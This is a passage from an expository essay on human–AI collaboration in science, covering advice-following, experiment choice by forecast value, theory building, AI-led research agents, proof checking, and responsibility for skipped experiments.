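Berger, Analytis and colleagues found that people followed advice too rarely and distinguished poorly between good and bad advice. The averages suggest that the second fault matters more for complementarity. People followed correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which in signal detection theory is a weak ability to tell the two apart ($d$ of about 0.43). If people kept that ability but followed advice at the best possible rate, they would get about 21.5 of the 34 disagreements right, only half a point more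 than by always following the AI. Encouraging people to trust a more accurate AI can bring a team up to the AI's level, but beating it by a useful margin requires a better way to recognise the AI's mistakes.

The same habits may also explain much of the split in the 2024 meta-analysis. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and a model 70% of the time, with independent errors. If she defers to the model at the rates above, the team scores 80.0%, the same as she scores alone. If their accuracies are reversed, the team scores 75.4%, which is 4.6 points below the model. When a person mostly keeps her own answer, the team scores close to its better member if she is that member, and some way below it if the model is. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest instead that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Some skill of that kind is probably needed to explain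 clear gains such as those on the bird photographs, because mostly keeping one's own answer wouldn't produce them.

The explanation has not been fully tested. Berger, Analytis and colleagues made the right comparison by testing both methods on the same cases, but their method is a vote rather than a rule fitted to past results. It also uses a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, and some of its advantage over advice may come from that extra judgment. None of the ten datasets involved research. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), includes geopolitical forecasts, which are closer to predicting experiments, but it compares the method with a majority vote among people. The method beat that vote by up to 10 points while needing 28–44% fewer human judgments.

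Different choices of tasks may explain some of the contrast. Yáñez and colleagues left out the strongest models, whereas the meta-analyses include many experiments in which the AI was much better than the participants and even a good rule would have added little.

A rival explanation is that people in these experiments never had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback.

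| Conditions | Comparisons | *g* against the better member | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback was associated with better results, particularly when the AI also explained its answers. Li and Steyvers' dot experiment, which included feedback, fits this pattern. But the estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 comparisons, and none of the 74 studies tested the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. If feedback helps because people learn from it, live teams could improve with practice.

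The three-way trial described at the start of this section could test the fitted rule. It already records the scientists' unaided predictions separately from the model's. If the scientists also state their confidence, the laboratory can fit a rule to some of the experiments and apply it to the rest. It could then compare the rule, the live team and each member working alone on the same questions.

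### Trials with researchers

Few experiments on human–AI teams involve scientists doing research. The closest to a full three-way trial is *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, in which Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce the numerical results of published social science papers and find errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some had help from a language model such as ChatGPT, and some gave an AI only minimal guidance while it did the checking.

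Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, and both did substantially better than AI-led teams. Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups, and AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. Human-only and AI-assisted teams were also better than AI-led teams at proposing and carrying out further checks on the results. The journal version is titled *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026).

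On these measures, the assisted teams achieved neither complementarity nor augmentation. This is an exception to the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, where teams tended to gain when people were stronger than the AI. People still guided the AI-led group, so it is not a true AI-alone group, but an AI without guidance would probably have done no better. The trial in the 2025 working paper tested what older tools added to researchers' work, and current models might well change the result.

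Other studies of researchers measure something narrower. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five of its authors reproduced results from 20 papers, with and without an AI agent. This measures augmentation among people who already had experience with such work. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) examines human oversight of AI-assisted social science, but its 20 runs per condition are too few to estimate complementarity precisely.

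*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large trial that did not test whether teams outperform people or AI alone, because it had no AI-alone group and did not measure whether papers improved. The researchers took 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and for about half of them emailed the authors feedback from a language model. Those authors posted 12.55% more revised versions over the next month than the control group, which received no email. Few authors revise a preprint in any given month, so the increase was roughly 80 extra versions across 15,542 papers. Some authors may have revised because the email reminded them of their paper, although Wang and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

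For predictions about experiments, the nearest evidence is still the BrainBench study by Yáñez and colleagues, which had no live teams.

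## Choosing experiments and dividing the rest of the research work

A laboratory can use a forecast to replace an experiment, as in the costed example of delegation, or to decide which experiments to run. In the second case, high confidence can be a reason to skip an experiment if the laboratory wants to learn how something works, or to run it first if the laboratory wants to find something that works.

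### How much an experiment would add to the forecast

In information theory, a result that had probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, so improbable results carry more. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a model gives a yes-or-no prediction with confidence $p$, and that confidence is right, the experiment yields on average

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

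| Model's confidence | Bits if the prediction holds | Bits if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.97 |

A laboratory learns as much, on average, from one experiment on a 60% prediction as from three or four experiments on 95% predictions. If all the experiments cost the same and matter equally, the laboratory should start with the predictions with the lowest confidence.

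This calculation needs calibrated confidence. If the model is right on only 70% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, experiments testing those answers yield 0.88 bits of information each, three times what the laboratory would expect. A laboratory that trusted the stated confidence would skip experiments that were well worth running.

A calibrated 95% prediction fails one time in 20, and the result then provides more than four bits of information. The failure may show that the papers the model learned from share a mistake, or that a detail of the experiment matters more than anyone thought. It may also come from a faulty experiment. If the experiment gives the wrong result 10% of the time, then after one result that contradicts a 95% prediction, the chance that the prediction was wrong is only about 32%. If an independent repeat gives the same result, the chance rises to 81%. A laboratory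 should therefore repeat a surprising experiment before it concludes that the literature is wrong.

Luo and colleagues warn that scientists may drop a study when a model predicts a different result from the one they expect. Sometimes that would be sensible, but the disagreement might instead point to a gap or an error in the literature, and the study could lead to a breakthrough. They also expect the opposite problem, that a result a model predicted with high confidence will look like a minor advance.

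The arithmetic supports their first warning. Suppose a model is 95% confident, an expert disagrees, and their errors are independent. If the expert is right 70% of the time when she is this sure, her disagreement raises the chance that the model is wrong from 5% to 11%, and the average information gained from the experiment rises from 0.29 to 0.50 bits. If she is right 90% of the time, the experiment yields 0.91 bits on average, almost as much as a fair coin toss. So if scientists have a good record on such questions, the studies they might drop because a model disagrees with them are among the more informative ones.

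A surprising outcome doesn't necessarily help a laboratory choose between explanations. If two theories both imply that an outcome is a coin toss, the experiment yields a full bit about the outcome and nothing about which theory is right. *ProbeAudit* (2026) tests whether AI systems choose experiments that separate the explanations. Each candidate mechanism predicts a numerical response to each possible experiment, and the planning system can run only some of the experiments. The test allows the earlier evidence to favour a wrong mechanism. After observing a response $y$, the planner updates the probability of each mechanism $h$ by

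$$p_{\text{new}}(h)\propto p_{\text{old}}(h)\,\exp\left[-\frac{(y-m_h)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

where $m_h$ is the response that $h$ predicts and $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the noise. Suppose the wrong mechanism starts at 90% and the right one at 10%, and the noise is 1. In an experiment for which they predict responses of 1 and 3, an observed response of 3 raises the right mechanism to 45%, and a second such response raises it to 86%. If the predictions were 1 and 1.2, a response of 1.2 would barely change the probabilities. Even with a misleading start, a planner can recover quickly if it picks experiments on which the mechanisms disagree.

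Experiments also differ in cost and importance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) writes the lowest expected cost of settling a question, starting from a set of hypotheses $H$, as

$$V(H)=\min_e\Bigl[c(e)+\sum_o P(o\mid e,H)\,V(H_{e,o})\Bigr]$$

Here $c(e)$ is the cost of experiment $e$, and $H_{e,o}$ is what remains uncertain after outcome $o$. An experiment with a low $c(e)$ can be a poor choice if most of its outcomes leave work that requires many more resources. Computing the best plan is intractable in general, so practical systems plan only one or a few steps ahead. $c(e)$ should also include equipment time, scarce samples and the risk that the experiment fails. The choice should also reflect how important the answer is. An experiment that yields 0.29 bits about whether a drug is safe may deserve priority over one that yields 0.97 bits about a minor side question.

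### Searching for something that works

A drug company tests compounds to find one that works, not to learn as much as possible about molecules. It can't sell a compound based on a prediction alone, so a predicted 95% chance of success is an excellent reason to run the test. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model this kind of research as a search through possible combinations. Thirty ingredients that can each be present or absent give over a billion combinations. A predictive model, which could be a scientist's theory or an AI, gives each combination a probability of success $q$.

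In their basic model, a success is worth 1 and every test costs $c$. The best policy is to rank the candidates by probability, test them in order as long as $q$ is at least $c$, and stop at the first success. If the laboratory is willing to test up to $n$ candidates, then

$$P(\text{success})=1-\prod_{z=1}^{n}(1-q_z),\qquad \text{average number of tests}=\sum_{z=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{z-1}(1-q_k)$$

The next table applies the formulas to three invented guides. A success is worth 100 units and a test costs 10, so the laboratory tests only candidates with at least a 10% chance of success.

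| Guide | Chances of the six best candidates | Most tests | Chance of success | Average tests | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist's intuition | 20, 15, 12, 10, 8, 7% | 4 | 46% | 3.1 | 15 |
| AI that rules out more candidates | 40, 20, 8, 5, 4, 3% | 2 | 52% | 1.6 | 36 |
| AI that finds more good candidates | 35, 25, 18, 14, 11, 7% | 5 | 69% | 2.9 | 41 |

Both AI guides raise the profit, but one lowers the number of candidates worth testing and the other raises it. Agrawal and colleagues show that both outcomes are possible, so a laboratory can't assume that better predictions will reduce its need for experiments.

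The simple ranking rule assumes that all successes have the same value, all tests cost the same, and a positive test is always right. It also assumes that the laboratory has no competitors, loses nothing by waiting, and doesn't run tests to improve its predictive model. Agrawal and colleagues relax most of these assumptions. When successes differ in value, a less likely candidate may be worth testing first. Suppose one compound has a 10% chance of being worth 200 and another has a 20% chance of being worth 100. Their expected values are equal, but the laboratory should test the first one first, even though ranking by confidence alone would put it second. If it works, the laboratory has the more valuable compound and can stop, and if it fails, the other is still available.

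Agrawal and colleagues also warn that better predictions may help little without investment in testing capacity. If choosing a candidate takes two weeks and testing it takes ten, an AI that chooses instantly shortens the cycle only from twelve weeks to ten. The laboratory could test several candidates at once, but it would pay for tests that an earlier success would have made unnecessary. With the third guide in the table, testing all five candidates together costs 50 instead of an average of 29 and cuts the expected profit from 41 to 19. Faster tests make testing one candidate at a time more practical. This is part of the case for "self-driving" laboratories, where robots run the tests and an AI updates its predictions after each one. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes a strong case for AI in research but accepts that physical experiments can remain the slowest step.

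Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much a language model's predictions help in choosing machine-learning experiments, where evaluating one idea can occupy processors for days. An AI agent proposed more solutions than it could run, and the model predicted which were most promising. This raised the average score on a set of research tasks modestly, from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could also run small pilot experiments, the score rose to 0.729. A laboratory could likewise use forecasts to choose candidates for pilots, and pilot results to choose candidates for full experiments.

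### Whether research becomes narrower

AI helps some fields more than others. In a later paper, *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where unexplained observations are scarce. If scientists move to the fields where the tools work best, research could concentrate on subjects that already have plenty of data.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found this pattern in 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted work as a whole covered a narrower range of subjects, moved towards areas with the most data, and prompted less follow-on engagement. Individual scientists may therefore have good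 career reasons to make choices that narrow the field.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues found the opposite trend in the publications of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine (*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, 2026). The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, which was 15.6% above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. The major fields also broadened, with papers spread more evenly over topics.

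Zheng and colleagues don't claim that language models caused this. Scientists whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI-assisted writing were already more exploratory than others before 2023, although the gap widened afterwards. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also links AI adoption to more novel and more cited research, and finds that the link depends heavily on how scientists adopt AI.

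The studies' findings differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers research that uses AI as a method, across several eras of AI, whereas Zheng and colleagues follow scientists in general after chatbots became widely available. Using a chatbot to read an unfamiliar literature may broaden a scientist's work, while needing a large dataset to train a model may narrow it. Neither study examined laboratories that choose experiments by a model's forecasts, so the danger that Luo and colleagues describe remains untested.

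That danger would grow if many laboratories used similar models. On BrainBench, the models mostly found the same questions difficult. Laboratories that followed such models would tend to skip the same experiments, and an error in the literature could survive because they all had confident forecasts that matched it. A laboratory can protect itself by reserving some experiments, perhaps one in ten, for questions that its scientists choose before they see any forecast. Agrawal and colleagues give another reason to do this. Tests in thinly studied areas may be less likely to succeed, but they supply data that improve later predictions.

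### Building theories

Luo and colleagues expected models to overtake people at prediction but thought human experts would still have a role in explaining the results. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, September 2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars on both tasks.

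Participants predicted which features of an academic paper, such as the estimated share of women among its authors, best indicate whether its title and abstract discuss racial or gender inequality. They also predicted which pairs of features matter in combination, and in which direction. They explained their predictions with a written theory and a causal diagram. They could revise their theories after seeing the patterns that a statistical analysis had found in a large set of papers.

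Li and colleagues scored the predictions from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. They scored each participant separately, and then the combined prediction of all the people and that of all the models.

| Prediction task | Average person | Average model | All people combined | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
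| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average model did significantly better than the average person on two of the four tasks. But combining predictions usually helped people more, because their predictions and errors were more diverse. On single features for race, people's combined predictions were significantly better than the models', and people kept an advantage on single features when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size. The models' combined predictions were better on pairs of features for race, but that difference could be due to chance.

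Error diversity did not help when nearly everyone made the same mistake. Only 18 of the 98 human and AI participants correctly chose the share of female authors as a predictor of writing about race, although it was one of the strongest. Everyone who chose one pair of features in the gender task got its direction wrong, so no rule for combining their answers could have recovered the right direction. A laboratory would have needed the data to find it.

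The models' theories were more elaborate. Those written before the models saw the results typically had about seven causal paths and five unobserved variables, compared with five and two in the human theories, and their explanations were two to three times as long. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the models' theories. Theories with more causal paths got higher ratings, but having more paths was not linked to more accurate predictions. A laboratory that chose the most convincing theory would tend to pick a more elaborate one without getting better forecasts.

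The human theories varied much more than the models' theories. On a numerical measure of meaning, they were on average 2.4 times as far from their group's centre. Between 92% and 100% of the models' explanations fell into clusters of similar texts, compared with 10–32% of the human ones. If a group's members all propose much the same explanation and it is wrong, the group is unlikely to include the right one, though variety alone doesn't make a theory good.

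When the results arrived, the models changed their theories 42% more than people did. People made larger changes when their predictions had been further off, but the size of the models' changes was almost unrelated to their errors. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may write a new theory from the longer prompt instead of correcting the old one. A scientist who asks a model to revise a theory should therefore check whether the evidence justifies each change.

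These differences suggest a division of labour in which several scientists propose theories independently and a model then works through complicated combinations of variables. Li and colleagues propose a similar team of "one AI, many humans", but they did not test it. Their study covered only one field and asked participants to explain correlations in published papers rather than design experiments. The human participants spent a median of just over two hours on the survey, and some might have done better with more time or a reward for accuracy.

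### What people did in AI-led projects

In the theory-building study, the researchers supplied the question, the variables and the data. A real project also needs someone to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the characters that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further funds for computing. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

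They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They had reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers and run hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

The agents mostly failed in judgment. They abandoned good hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned to spend 36–48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

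Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues note that the program's rejections do not show that it can recognise good research, because both papers were bad.

People had written the questions and set the budgets. During the runs, they fixed a software fault, gave each agent an extra day and asked for clearer writing. Their largest contribution was recognising at the end that the work did not answer the question. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

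Google's Co-Scientist involves people earlier. A scientist sets a goal, and several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses for reaching it. The scientist can add ideas or objections, and people decide which hypotheses to test in the laboratory. In its early biomedical tests, specialists helped select existing drugs to try against leukaemia cells. People therefore make the decisions that the agents of Kirgis and colleagues handled worst. A laboratory would also have to test some of the rejected hypotheses to find out how much human selection adds.

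Better software may take over some of this judgment. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, studied agents that run simulated experiments to discover a hidden law. In about a quarter of the failures they analysed, the agent kept a hypothesis despite recognising evidence against it. Giving agents a running record of every hypothesis, the results for and against it, and the questions still open improved performance on all three sets of tasks, and raised accuracy by up to 21% on a set about enzyme reactions. But a program could score the agent's final law because each simulation had a right answer, whereas human experts had to judge whether the agents of Kirgis and colleagues had answered the question at all.

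Li and colleagues describe two systems, AUTOCOG and Auto-Psych, that already run psychology projects with very little human involvement, including experiments on people recruited online. The systems have reproduced and improved on accounts of known phenomena, such as what makes a series of coin tosses look random. Nobody has compared them with human-led projects on the same questions. They also work in a field where new experiments can be quick and cheap, unlike in many other fields.

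### When a check can replace confidence

Checking can take even less work in mathematics. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions no matter who or what wrote the proof, so a mathematician doesn't need to know how confident the model was.

A confidence signal is worth more when checks are expensive, because it reduces the number needed to find a success. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts succeed, but 40% of the attempts picked out by a good signal do. If the attempts are independent, a laboratory needs an average of 10 checks to find a success without the signal and 2.5 with it.

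| Cost of one check | Without the signal | With the signal | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01, for a formal proof | $0.10 | $0.025 | $0.075 |
| $10,000, for an experiment | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The mathematician can let the model keep trying to find a proof, but whether the biologist can afford her experiment may depend on the model's confidence. She will also leave many forecasts unchecked, and her only protection against their errors is knowing how often forecasts made with the same confidence are wrong.

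Luo and colleagues suggested that mathematics might gain less from their approach than fields that rely on recognising patterns. This may be true of using the literature to forecast results, but Li and colleagues cite AI systems that have solved previously unsolved mathematical problems. Even a model that is usually wrong can be useful when a program can reject its wrong answers.

A proof assistant checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. If a mathematician asks about all groups and the model proves a theorem about finite groups, the proof assistant will accept the proof although it doesn't answer her question. A person who understands the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

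Some tasks in machine-learning research have results that are easy to check, and others don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small language model. Their own agents failed on questions for which no program could compute a score. The two kinds of task differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a laboratory can hand over more of the work when it can define success in advance and measure it easily.

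### Who can check the work and who answers for it

The original authors could review the agents' papers thoroughly because they had spent months on the same questions. If a laboratory gave all such questions to agents from the start, it would eventually have nobody with that experience. Delegating predictions could have a similar effect. If the model takes every question on which it is confident, new researchers see only the difficult ones and have few chances to learn from ordinary cases. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* suggests that experienced researchers can use AI particularly effectively because they have the judgment to choose a direction and interpret results. A laboratory that wants such people in ten years has to keep training them, for example by having newcomers forecast and analyse some experiments before they see the model's answer.

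Changes in how teams share work may also affect who can check it. Zheng and colleagues examined statements of who did what in 137,120 papers. After 2022, each contributor reported fewer roles, and co-authors shared fewer roles. Validation became a more common role, which should help catch errors. But if one member of a team understands only the statistics and another only the cell cultures, neither can easily check the other's part. The study doesn't show that AI caused these changes.

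Journals generally don't accept an AI system as an author, because an author has to answer for the work. Who is responsible within a laboratory depends on how the team uses the model. Under advice, the scientist who made the final decision is responsible. Under combination or delegation, no individual may have looked at a given answer, so responsibility falls on whoever approved the rule, chose the threshold and decided how often to test them. Naming a scientist as responsible for 200 forecasts a day doesn't help if she has time to examine only five.

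A wrongly skipped experiment is harder to trace than a wrong forecast that someone acted on, because it leaves no result to question. The laboratory should therefore record each decision to skip an experiment, along with the forecast, the model's confidence and version, and the person or rule that decided. If a later study contradicts the forecast, the laboratory can look up the other experiments it skipped for the same reason and decide which to run.
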